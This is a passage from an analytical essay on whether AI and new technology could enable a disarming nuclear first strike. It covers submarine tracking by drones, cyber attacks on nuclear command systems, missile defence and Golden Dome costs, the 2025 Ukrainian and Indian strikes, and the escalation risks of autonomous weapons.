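An attacker could send an underwater drone to follow each SSBN instead of searching the ocean, but an SSBN can stay at sea for months, and a drone would struggle to follow one for that long. Stefanick cites a Chinese design study of a large drone with an improved power source that could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h in about 12 days, or 560 km at 19 km/h in little more than a day. Diesel engines would give a drone more range but make it noisy, and a small reactor with good soundproofing would make it almost as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

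Drones working in relays would need replacements waiting everywhere, because nobody knows in advance where the SSBN will go. Stefanick assumes one drone can call another from 10 km away. Covering 10 million square km would then take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. He considers 10 km optimistic, because the SSBN might detect a signal loud enough to carry that far.

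The number of drones needed depends heavily on the assumed range at which they can communicate secretly. If that range were 50 km, 4,000 drones would be enough, and a rich country could conceivably build that many. They would still need the speed and endurance to keep up with a submarine, but a breakthrough in quiet underwater communication would help this method more than longer-lasting batteries.

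### The forecast of transparent oceans

In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) reached the much more alarming conclusion that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. Although Western navies made their submarines orders of magnitude quieter during the Cold War, Bradbury and colleagues expected that future efforts to avoid detection would only reduce its probability from "very likely" to "likely", and warned that the task might be impossible.

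They reached this forecast through structured expert judgement. After a two-day workshop in 2019, they listed developments that would matter, such as better drones and underwater communication, and initially gave each an even chance of happening. They then judged how strongly each would affect the others. For instance, they thought that if underwater communication improved enough, drones had about a 75 per cent chance of doing so too. Software combined these judgements into an overall probability.

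The method keeps a group's opinions consistent, but it doesn't calculate any sensor's range. Bradbury and colleagues also define a transparent ocean as one where sensors may detect large objects such as submarines. An attacker would need to track every submarine at once, which is much harder. Stefanick's and Sanchez's work is better evidence about the next twenty years because it tests particular detection methods against known physical limits.

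Bradbury and colleagues make a good argument against ruling out sensors one at a time. They argue that nobody can forecast science in detail more than about a decade ahead, so the method that eventually works may be one nobody has thought of yet. A sudden speed-up in sensing research would make this more likely. But unexpected advances could also help submarines hide, and it is hard to see why the experts were so confident that they wouldn't.

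### Why some fleets are more exposed than others

Stefanick's main argument is that new technology will protect SSBNs more than it threatens them. A state defending its own coastal waters can connect seabed sensors to the shore by cable, recharge drones nearby and use active sonar freely, because it doesn't need to hide. It can also collect years of data on local noise to train its algorithms, while an intruder has to operate quietly and far from home.

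The longer an attack submarine searches for an SSBN, the more likely it is to pass one of the defender's sensors. If an American attack submarine would take 125 days on average to find an SSBN, and the defender's sensors would take 40 days on average to find the attack submarine, the defender has a 76 per cent chance of finding the attack submarine before it finds the SSBN. Adding sensors improves those odds. An SSBN can also sail over a known line of sensors to expose anyone following it. Russia has designed a drone that imitates a submarine, and China announced a plan in 2017 to spend about $300 million on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas.

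This argument is most convincing for a long war in which the SSBNs are already at sea. An attacker that chose when to strike could try to follow them from port in peacetime, which Stefanick considers the most plausible approach. This would require a large share of the American attack submarines, and the defender would be watching for them near its ports. But for a fleet as small as China's, with six SSBNs and some of them in port, the number of attack submarines needed is not implausible.

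China's ballistic missile submarines are more exposed than those of the other large powers. They are probably noisier, and they have to pass American and Japanese sensors to reach the open Pacific. China's latest submarine missile, with a range of 9,000 to 10,000 km, can hit much of the western United States from home waters, so the boats don't have to leave. Those waters include the Bohai Gulf, which has an average depth of only 18 metres, barely enough to submerge an SSBN. In a conventional war, China's home waters would also be full of ships and submarines, some of which might sink an SSBN by accident.

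Russia has quieter submarines and defended bastions in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, but it has to commit ships, aircraft and attack submarines to guarding the bastions. Finland's entry into NATO has also brought the alliance's territory within 200 km of some of Russia's most important submarine bases.

American SSBNs mostly operate without such protection because they have so much ocean to hide in. Their missiles have a range of about 12,000 km, and a circle of that radius around Beijing covers most of the Pacific and Indian Oceans, the Mediterranean and part of the Atlantic. The navy escorts the submarines to deep water because an enemy might detect them as they leave port.

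British and French SSBNs can also use the open ocean, but both fleets are small. Israel's diesel-electric submarines have to come near the surface periodically to recharge their batteries, though some modern designs can stay down for weeks. A small fleet is more vulnerable because an attacker has to get fewer boats at sea. The same attacker that would have a 59 per cent chance of getting all five boats in a larger fleet would have a 90 per cent chance of getting the one boat Britain has at sea.

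## Disabling command systems and intercepting surviving missiles

An attacker that misses a submarine or a few mobile launchers might still escape retaliation. It could stop the crews from receiving an order to fire, or it could shoot down the missiles they launch.

### What the command system does

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that American NC3, the network for detecting an attack and ordering a response, consists of more than 150 systems. Shanahan (2025), a retired general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the air force alone owns over 100 of them, and that many ordinary military networks also feed into NC3. Some parts are much easier to attack than others.

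| Part | What it does | How exposed it is |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning satellites | Detect the heat of a missile launch | Exposed, because their orbits are predictable |
| Early-warning radars | Track approaching missiles | Exposed, because they are large and fixed |
| Communications satellites | Carry warnings and orders | Individually exposed, but an attacker may face hundreds |
| Transmitters for submarines | Send very low frequency signals that reach a little way underwater | Exposed, because the antennas are huge and fixed |
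| Airborne command posts | Let commanders give orders from the air | Hard to track, because the curve of the Earth hides them from distant radars |
| Deep bunkers | Protect leaders and their staff | Very hard to destroy, since some are about 700 metres down |

Winter-Levy thinks AI could help an attacker find mobile and airborne command posts, and perhaps aim weapons at early-warning satellites. AI would do little against a deep bunker, because the attacker may already know where it is and still be unable to destroy it. But leaders in a bunker need cables or antennas to communicate with missile crews, and this equipment has to come up to the surface somewhere.

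### What a delay would be worth

Hardly anyone expects an attacker to disable a large command system permanently, so the reason to attack one is mainly to delay retaliation. According to the forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an attack on leaders and headquarters would delay retaliation by minutes or hours. The attacker could use that time to search for the remaining weapons, so it would no longer have to destroy everything at once. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale points out that missiles from submarines near the coast can hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

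How much a blackout helps the attacker depends on the weapon. A half-hour blackout could keep missiles in their silos until the attacker's ICBMs arrived. It would help less against mobile launchers that have left their garrisons, because the area each one could be in keeps growing during the search. It would hardly help against submarines. In Stefanick's model of an American search, an extra day of searching adds only about a 1.6 per cent chance of finding a given SSBN.

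A delay therefore helps an attacker most against weapons whose positions it already knows. A sudden blackout would also warn the target, because commanders whose satellites and radars all failed within a few minutes would have good reason to suspect an attack and start moving their aircraft and launchers.

### Breaking in through software

Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, and also the hardest to assess. By 2026 AI models were finding serious flaws in software that people had used for years, and both attackers and defenders can use such models. The defender can search its own source code, which the attacker may never see, and fix what it finds. But the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, and old military systems are slow to change. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems.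 Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* cited a report by the AI company Anthropic that governments and other groups were trying to use advanced AI for cyber operations. Those attempts show interest but reveal little about whether anyone could get into a nuclear network.

A single flaw would rarely let an attacker disable a state's nuclear command system, because states send nuclear orders through several networks that use different frequencies and software. Some of the equipment may not be digital. If a state has 20 independent ways to send an order, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of blocking each, the attacker has only a 36 per cent chance of blocking them all. A flaw common to many of the channels would greatly improve the attacker's odds, so the variety of equipment matters as much as the number of channels.

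The attacker also can't rehearse on the real target, because a test that shut down part of a rival's command system could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker has to practise on a copy instead, and the copy's accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about a network that its owner keeps secret. If the owner replaces a router or fixes a flaw for an unrelated reason, the attack may stop working, and the attacker may not find out until they try to use it.

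The attacker would probably need lasting access to the network to keep up with such changes, and the longer the access lasts, the more chances the victim has to discover it. An intruder who only wants to read messages may use the same access as one who plans to block them, so a government that found an intruder in its nuclear network during a crisis could reasonably assume that the intruder planned to block messages. It might then disperse its forces, or decide to fire while it still could. Schelling's reciprocal fear can arise even if the intruder never meant to attack.

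Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warned a year later that AI was already entering the work that supports NC3, including intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. An attacker could try to corrupt those assessments instead of disrupting communications links. Shanahan gives the example of faked audio of a political leader, and notes that people under great stress tend to trust machines too much. But such deception is hard to control, because a clumsy attempt to make the victim doubt a real warning might instead convince it that a false one is real.

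### Orders that outlive the government

Some states have arranged for retaliation even if an attack kills their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. The instructions are secret, so an attacker that killed the whole British government and cut every link to the submarine would still face about 40 warheads without knowing whether the commander had orders to fire them.

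The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Lalwani and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it was designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it judged that the national leadership had been destroyed. Most accounts include a human step, in which a small crew in a bunker would confirm that contact with the leaders had been lost and then launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire.

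A leader can also authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they come under attack and can't reach the capital. President Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders such authority in the late 1950s. Advance authority makes killing the leader less useful to an attacker, but it also lets more people make the decision, and they may have worse information. Automating more of the process would carry a similar risk of an unintended war.

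These arrangements preserve the order to retaliate but not the weapons. A letter is useless if the submarine carrying it has been sunk, and Perimeter needs working sensors and transmitters as well as surviving missiles. An attacker that could already find the weapons would gain little from cutting command links, and, at least against Britain or Russia, one that couldn't find them would gain much less than it might expect.

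### Ten surviving warheads

Suppose a first strike leaves the victim with ten warheads, and the attacker's missile defence has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average one gets through, and the chance that none does is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent.

| Warheads fired in retaliation | Average that get through at 90% interception | Chance of none at 90% | Chance of none at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
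| 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 90% |
| 40, as on one British submarine | 4 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 80, as on one American submarine | 8 | 0.02% | 45% |

This effect worried Kent and Thaler, who thought competitive missile defences would generally reduce stability. A defence that intercepts 90 per cent of ten surviving warheads might reduce the number of cities destroyed from ten to one.

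Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, list several limited attacks that advocates of missile defence hope to stop, including a "ragged retaliation" by whatever survives a first strike. Others include a limited strike by Russia or China, meant to coerce, which might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, and an unauthorised launch by a single Russian submarine, which could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads.

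### Telling warheads from decoys

A long-range missile's flight has three phases. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, its warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the last phase, they re-enter the atmosphere, less than a minute before they explode. Only one deployed system defends the continental United States against ICBMs. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which attack warheads in midcourse.

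Midcourse gives the defender the most time, but it also favours decoys. With no air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains that about a minute before impact, the interceptor's own sensors can detect the objects only as points of light, and they can't make out shapes until the last few seconds. The defender would therefore fire four or five interceptors at every object it couldn't rule out, so 44 interceptors would be enough for 8 to 11 objects. If each of ten warheads travelled with nine convincing decoys, the defender would need 400 to 500 interceptors, and the existing ones cost about $70 million each.

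The interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If each had an independent 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead, firing four at it would give a 96 per cent chance of at least one hit. But the interceptors share designs, sensors and software, so whatever makes one miss may make all four miss. The tests were also easier than a war would be. In every successful test, the planners chose a time when the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor with the difference in advance. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once.

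The Pentagon's testing office is somewhat more positive, concluding that the system has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society also accepts that the system may offer some defense against the simplest threats, so the disagreement is mostly about how hard it would be for an enemy to build better decoys.

A state planning a first strike could prepare its missile defences in advance, while a state under surprise attack could not. The United States has a floating radar, based in Hawaii, that can observe warheads for much of their flight if the navy has moved it into position beforehand. An American ship that destroyed an ICBM-range target in a 2020 test first had to move to a better location. But a rival might notice these movements. It could also attack the few large radars on which the defence depends, or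 explode one of its surviving warheads high above the atmosphere to disrupt the sensors before the rest arrive.

### Why interceptors in space have to be so numerous

Hitting a missile during its boost phase avoids the problem of decoys, since the missile hasn't released them yet. The missile is also still one large target with a bright exhaust. But an interceptor has only a few minutes to reach it, so it has to be launched from nearby. Ships and aircraft might get close enough to North Korea, but interceptors would have to be based in space to reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China.

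Satellites in low orbit don't stay above one place. They circle the Earth roughly every hour and a half while the Earth turns beneath them, and nearly all of them are out of range at any moment. The number needed depends on how far each interceptor can fly in the time available. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square km, so

interceptors in orbit for each one in range ≈ 510 million / (π × reach²)

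where the reach, in km, is the interceptor's speed multiplied by its flying time. If it flies at 4 km a second, the results are as follows.

| Time left after detection and decision | Reach | Interceptors in orbit for each one in range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 240 km | 2,800 |
| 1.5 minutes | 360 km | 1,250 |
| 2 minutes | 480 km | 700 |
| 3 minutes | 720 km | 310 |

This simple version ignores the height of the orbits, and designers can save some interceptors by concentrating the orbits over the latitudes that matter. But halving the time available to intercept a missile still quadruples the number of interceptors needed, and a second missile launched from the same place at the same moment still doubles it.

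An American Physical Society report maps a constellation of 1,600 interceptors that would guarantee one interceptor for each of four Hwasong-15 missiles launched in quick succession, as long as the system fired almost automatically. The Hwasong-15 uses liquid fuel and burns relatively slowly. Writers often cite the 1,600 figure as the number of interceptors the United States would need to stop one North Korean missile. VCDNP's *Strategic Missile Defence*, a Vienna research centre's account of the study's findings, gives 1,600 for a single solid-fuel missile and more than 16,000 for ten.

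The two versions are compatible if a solid-fuel missile, which burns out faster, requires about four times as many interceptors as a liquid-fuel one. Either way, 1,600 interceptors must be in orbit, though only one would fire at each missile. The system needs even more if it has to be more careful or cover more territory. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, a critique of current American plans, estimates that defending the whole continental United States against ten solid-fuel missiles would take about 40,000 interceptors.

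### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on a national missile defence against attacks by any country, including Russia and China. His administration soon named it Golden Dome. In September 2026 the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, described a narrower first goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against an attack on American leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The second stage, due in 2035, will depend on newer technology.

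The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching the president's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, 60 per cent of it for space-based interceptors. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reported that the estimate assumes 7,800 of these interceptors, which together could engage only ten targets at once. They would orbit so low that air resistance could bring them down within about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would mean building around 31,000. The space layer alone would cost roughly $72 billion for each missile it could stop at one time, and an enemy could add an eleventh missile for a tiny fraction of that.

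Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates misunderstand his design. He may be right, but the Pentagon has kept most of the design secret and refused to brief CBO. Tom Karako, the missile defence specialist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to make assumptions about the number and types of interceptors. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is quoted by Responsible Statecraft with a simpler explanation for the gap, which is that the administration is not building what the order described.

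Harrison is probably also the source of a much larger figure. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The closest published figure is Harrison's estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years, or $4.4 trillion with inflation, which *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) reports. This is an outside estimate, not a government plan. Harrison has estimated the cost of many possible designs, and *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives his range as $250 billion to $2.4 trillion. CBO's design fits Winter-Levy's description better and costs about a third as much.

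The space-based hardware is at an early stage. Twelve contractors passed ground tests of parts of their interceptor designs in the summer of 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The first large tests of Golden Dome as a whole checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion in one-off funding and only $398 million through the regular budget. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), Senate appropriators proposed in November to add $9.4 billion to the regular amount, said relying on one-off money threatened the programme, and demanded an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money from earlier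 years, although Guetlein had warned in August that the funding dispute put the programme at risk.

Even a complete system of the kind CBO describes would struggle against a surviving submarine. If a Russian SSBN fired 16 missiles in quick succession and the space layer stopped ten without a failure, the other six could still release about 38 warheads, which the remaining defences would have to stop. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, call such a defence expensive and brittle, and think Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Their judgement seems right for a large or concentrated retaliation, but it is less certain for two or three missiles fired separately by mobile launchers, which an attacker with good sensors would be most likely to face.

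A missile defence can worry a rival long before it works. The American Physical Society notes that American interceptors on land and at sea could soon outnumber the Chinese missiles expected to survive an American first strike. Guetlein's focus on protecting leaders from a surprise attack is defensive and would make the American command system harder to destroy. But a Chinese planner would have to consider that the United States could use the same interceptors against China's retaliation.

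### What AI could improve

AI could help most with identifying decoys and with speed. A machine-learning program could combine data from many sensors to look for small differences between a warhead and a balloon, such as how they wobble or cool. But it would need examples to learn from, and countries keep recordings of their best decoys secret from their enemies. Winter-Levy suggests that a rival could even alter its missile tests to give observers misleading data.

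Speed matters most in the boost phase. In the table above, cutting half a minute from detection and decision through software alone raises the interceptors' flying time from 1 minute to 1.5 and reduces the number needed from 2,800 to 1,250. But people would use much of that half minute to check that the launch is real. A system that skipped this check might fire at an ordinary space rocket, or an enemy could trick it into wasting its interceptors on cheap rockets before launching the real missiles.

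AI can't make an enemy's missile burn for longer, and it can't stop most orbiting interceptors from being too far away when the missile launches. Better materials might make interceptors lighter and faster, and pimpale expects AI to make them cheap enough for a superpower to afford about 100,000 in orbit.

### Going around the defence

A state that doubted its missiles would get through could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. The American Physical Society lists cruise missiles, gliders that manoeuvre at very high speed, short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast, weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, and underwater drones. Golden Dome is supposed to stop several of these, including cruise missiles and gliders, but stopping each one requires different sensors and interceptors from those that work against an ICBM.

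Missile defence can't stop weapons that arrive by sea or in a lorry. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles to a port. A state could also smuggle a small nuclear device into an enemy country, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its bombers. Retaliation doesn't have to be quick to deter, so it would hardly matter if a torpedo took several days to arrive. A hidden device would be riskier, because its owner would have to trust the people guarding it for years, and the other country, if it found the device in peacetime, would probably see it as preparation for an attack.

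## Drones, conventional strikes and autonomous weapons against nuclear forces

A state can also attack nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. Because conventional explosions are smaller, destroying a mobile launcher with one takes far better tracking than it would with a nuclear warhead. A bomber parked in the open is much easier to destroy, since its position is known and a small explosive charge can set its fuel alight.

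Leaders would probably find a conventional attack easier to order than a nuclear one, because it would kill fewer people and wouldn't break the nuclear taboo, though it would also be less likely to disarm the victim. A state already at war can also attack only part of the enemy's nuclear force, such as a few bombers, and bet that the enemy won't start a nuclear war over the loss.

According to Horowitz and colleagues, Russian leaders have long feared that the United States could combine long-range conventional missiles with missile defences to neutralise Russia's deterrent. The two attacks of 2025 were much smaller than such an attack, and neither led to nuclear use.

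### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia and launched from cargo lorries nearby. Two of the bases were more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, written within days of the attack, reports that the planning took over 18 months.

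The evidence suggests that Ukraine hit fewer aircraft than it initially claimed. It said it had hit 41, including a third of Russia's cruise-missile bombers. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the probable losses at seven Tu-95MS long-range bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3s and a cargo plane. American officials thought the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The Insider, which also counted damaged aircraft, estimated that 12 to 14 bombers were out of service, at least temporarily.

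This was a serious loss for the Russian air force, which can no longer buy new Tu-95s, but it barely affected Russia's ability to retaliate. CSIS counts about 65 bombers with a strategic nuclear role, carrying about a fifth of Russia's strategic warheads. If each bomber has an equal share, the seven lost accounted for about 2 per cent of all Russia's strategic warheads. Even an attack that destroyed every bomber would have left Russia with its submarines and land-based missiles.

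The bombers were exposed partly because they need runways at least 3,000 metres long, and only four Russian airfields were suitable for basing them permanently (Starchak 2025, *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*). After repeated Ukrainian attacks on one of these, Engels, the air force moved some bombers to Belaya and Olenya, where the drones later hit them in the open. Russia had talked about building shelters since 2022 but had not built any, partly because its planners assumed that fear of a nuclear response would deter anyone from attacking part of the nuclear force.

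That response didn't come, and CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture. CSIS thinks the attack met a condition for nuclear use in Russian doctrine, which covers attacks on military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". That reading seems too broad, since the missiles and submarines could still respond. Starchak suggests that Russia had turned the bombers into ordinary military targets by using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. In an attack video analysed by Janes, a drone flies beneath a cruise missile already mounted on a bomber's wing.

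Russia might react differently to a similar attack by the United States. CSIS notes that the Kremlin has responded more forcefully when it believed the West was involved in Ukrainian strikes. After Ukraine hit Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, a deputy foreign minister warned Washington that Russia's response could be "asymmetrical".

The attack shows that cheap drones can destroy bombers on the ground, even thousands of kilometres from the front. Starchak expects that similar operations could reach submarines in dock and missile units whose coordinates are known. But Ukraine didn't attack any submarine at sea or mobile launcher on patrol, so its success provides almost no evidence about whether drones could find them.

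### India's strikes on Pakistani bases

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Over the next two days it attacked Pakistan's air defences with drones that home in on radar signals. Early on 10 May, it attacked at least eleven military sites with cruise missiles, other long-range weapons and decoy drones.

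The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction of the conflict between India and Pakistan, concludes that India's final attack largely overcame Pakistan's air defences. Satellite pictures of the bases showed damaged hangars and cratered runways, but no clear evidence that India had destroyed any aircraft. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis judged that the damage would not disable the bases. At Sargodha, repairs to the runway were visible the next day.

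Whether India attacked Pakistan's nuclear forces is disputed. SIPRI says India attacked air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-enabled autonomous weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation, and states that India launched such an attack in 2025.

The public evidence supports SIPRI's wording better. One of the bases, Nur Khan, is in the same military compound as the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, but the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. Social media posts claimed that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied this, and the Stimson Center traced the story to false reports of radiation leaks and video of unknown origin. Most of the visible damage came from missiles,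 which people had presumably aimed at fixed sites beforehand.

Pakistan replied with conventional missiles and drones. There were reports that its prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister denied them within hours. A ceasefire followed the same day. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* cites a New York Times report that the Nur Khan strike particularly worried American officials. The strike can't have been the only cause of their alarm, because the vice-president had telephoned India's prime minister several hours before it, acting on intelligence that Washington has not explained.

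*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), an interview-based study by the London think tank BASIC, found that neither side had much incentive to use nuclear weapons first and that most of the escalation was deliberate. It also found that India believes it showed it can strike Pakistan conventionally despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons, while Pakistan believes its response denied India that freedom. Each may therefore take more risks in the next crisis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) adds that Pakistan had to consider the constant risk of misperception when choosing its conventional response.

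India showed that it can hit fixed bases across much of Pakistan. It made no known attempt to find dispersed launchers or destroy stored warheads, both of which a disarming strike would have to do.

### Conventional wars that threaten nuclear forces

James Acton uses "entanglement" to describe how nuclear and conventional forces have become mixed together. They may share bases, radars, satellites or stretches of sea, so a state trying only to win a conventional war can destroy some of its enemy's nuclear forces, or appear to be trying to. Russia's bombers and the compound at Nur Khan are examples.

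Attack submarines could cause the same problem in a war between the United States and China. American submarines would have good conventional reasons to enter the waters where China's SSBNs patrol, because Chinese warships and attack submarines there could threaten American carriers. But a sonar crew that picks up a faint signal from a submarine may not be able to tell whether it is an attack submarine or an SSBN, and waiting to find out gives the other submarine time to fire.

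Suppose 25 Chinese submarines are at sea, three of them SSBNs, and the Americans sink ten without knowing which are which. They would have an 80 per cent chance of sinking at least one SSBN. Chinese leaders might know only that a submarine had failed to report, not whether the Americans had sunk it by mistake or had begun to hunt the whole fleet. Even if every SSBN survived, the Americans might have destroyed ships and aircraft protecting them. Each loss would give China more reason to expect an American first strike.

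The US Navy could order its crews to spare China's SSBNs, but the order would be hard to obey and China couldn't verify it. Staying out of the area would be a clearer signal, though it would also give China's attack submarines a refuge. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, warns that underwater drones could set off a false alarm through a collision, a malfunction or puzzling behaviour near an SSBN.

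### What autonomy adds

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, when a state does something it never intended, from inadvertent escalation, when it acts deliberately but doesn't realise it has crossed an enemy's red line. Autonomous weapons could cause either. A drone might malfunction and hit the wrong building, or it might hit its intended target, a regional headquarters, without its owner knowing that the headquarters also passes on nuclear orders. Software that attacks computer networks could similarly enter a nuclear system unintentionally.

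Keeping a person in charge of each decision to fire reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defence missiles in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft. People made the final decision both times, but they trusted an automated system that was wrong.

Some states might also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. A nuclear-armed drone could stay in the air longer than a bomber crew can, which would make it harder to catch on the ground. B-2 crews have flown for about 40 hours at most, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. But a drone would have nobody on board to take back control if it malfunctioned or an enemy hacked it. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear torpedo, would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York at its reported top speed. Two governments could agree to end a war in that time, but a recall signal might not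 reach the torpedo underwater.

Conventional autonomous weapons could affect nuclear decisions even if they were never used against nuclear forces. If one side's forces react much faster, the other may fear that it will lose before its leaders understand what is happening. Horowitz and colleagues think such a state might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to fire, or use nuclear weapons early. They also think automation could help, because faster analysis of sensor data might reassure leaders that no surprise attack is coming, and cheap robotic weapons might narrow the gap between strong and weak states, making the weaker ones less dependent on nuclear weapons. Ukraine's attack is consistent with cheap weapons narrowing that gap, but it also shows that a state without nuclear weapons can now damage the nuclear forces of one that has thousands.

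### Wars that a third party starts

A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. During the Cold War, people feared that a small nuclear state might deliberately set one off between the superpowers. Johnson (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that AI makes this more plausible because a third party would no longer need a nuclear weapon. It could attack a country's early-warning system through software, or spread convincing false information during a crisis, when leaders are short of time and tend to rely on intuition.

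His main example is a fake news story from 2016 claiming that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The example shows that a senior official can fall for a crude fake, but posting a tweet is a much smaller step than ordering a launch, and Israel quickly denied the story.

The 2025 conflict was a harder test, because Asif was defence minister again and false reports were widespread. ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025) describes a SIPRI warning about the danger of combining disinformation with strikes on nuclear-related sites. Still, neither government is known to have changed its nuclear posture because of a false report. Pakistan's military could check for itself whether the Kirana Hills site was intact. False information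 is probably more dangerous when a government can't check it in time, such as a report that missiles are already in the air.

Ukraine's method may be more useful to a third party than fake news. Ukraine claimed responsibility at once, but Starchak asks how a government would identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility. Drones launched from a lorry inside the victim's country have no flight path that can be traced back to a foreign border.

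### Whether swarms reward the side that moves first

Some writers fear that large autonomous forces will favour whoever attacks first, much as earlier writers worried about missiles with several warheads. Whether attacking first gives an advantage depends on how each side stores its weapons. Suppose two states each keep 1,000 drones in 20 containers of 50. If one drone has a 20 per cent chance of destroying a container, ten have an 89 per cent chance. A state that sent 200 drones first would destroy about 890 of its enemy's and have 800 left. But if every drone had its own hiding place, the same 200 would destroy about 40 at most, and the attacker would end up with the smaller force.

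A state that won such a battle would still face its enemy's nuclear weapons. To disarm the enemy, its drones would also have to reach every launcher and submarine, which recent wars suggest would be hard.

Small drones have a short range, which Ukraine overcame by driving them to their targets. That works against a fixed base. Once a launcher leaves its garrison, it could soon be anywhere in an area too large for a small drone to search on one battery. Larger drones can search for longer but are easier for air defences to detect. Underwater drones struggle to communicate, and Horowitz and colleagues point out that an enemy could jam the surface relays that might help. Even a brief delay in communication could be enough to lose track of a submarine.

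Large numbers of drones don't guarantee success either. By 9 May 2025, India had reported several hundred Pakistani drone attacks, and the Stimson Center found that Indian defences had largely defeated them. Many of the drones were reportedly basic models meant to clutter Indian radars. The night before Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers, Russia launched 472 drones at Ukraine, its largest wave yet. Ukraine still carried out its attack the next day, with a quarter as many drones. Surprise and closeness to the target made up for the smaller number.

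Defences against drones can also improve. In 2025 the US military was buying 690 Coyote interceptors at $130,000 each, which is much more than a small drone costs but far less than a bomber. CSIS thinks that, as well as equipment, the US armed forces need legal authority to shoot down drones over US territory and more people trained to do it.

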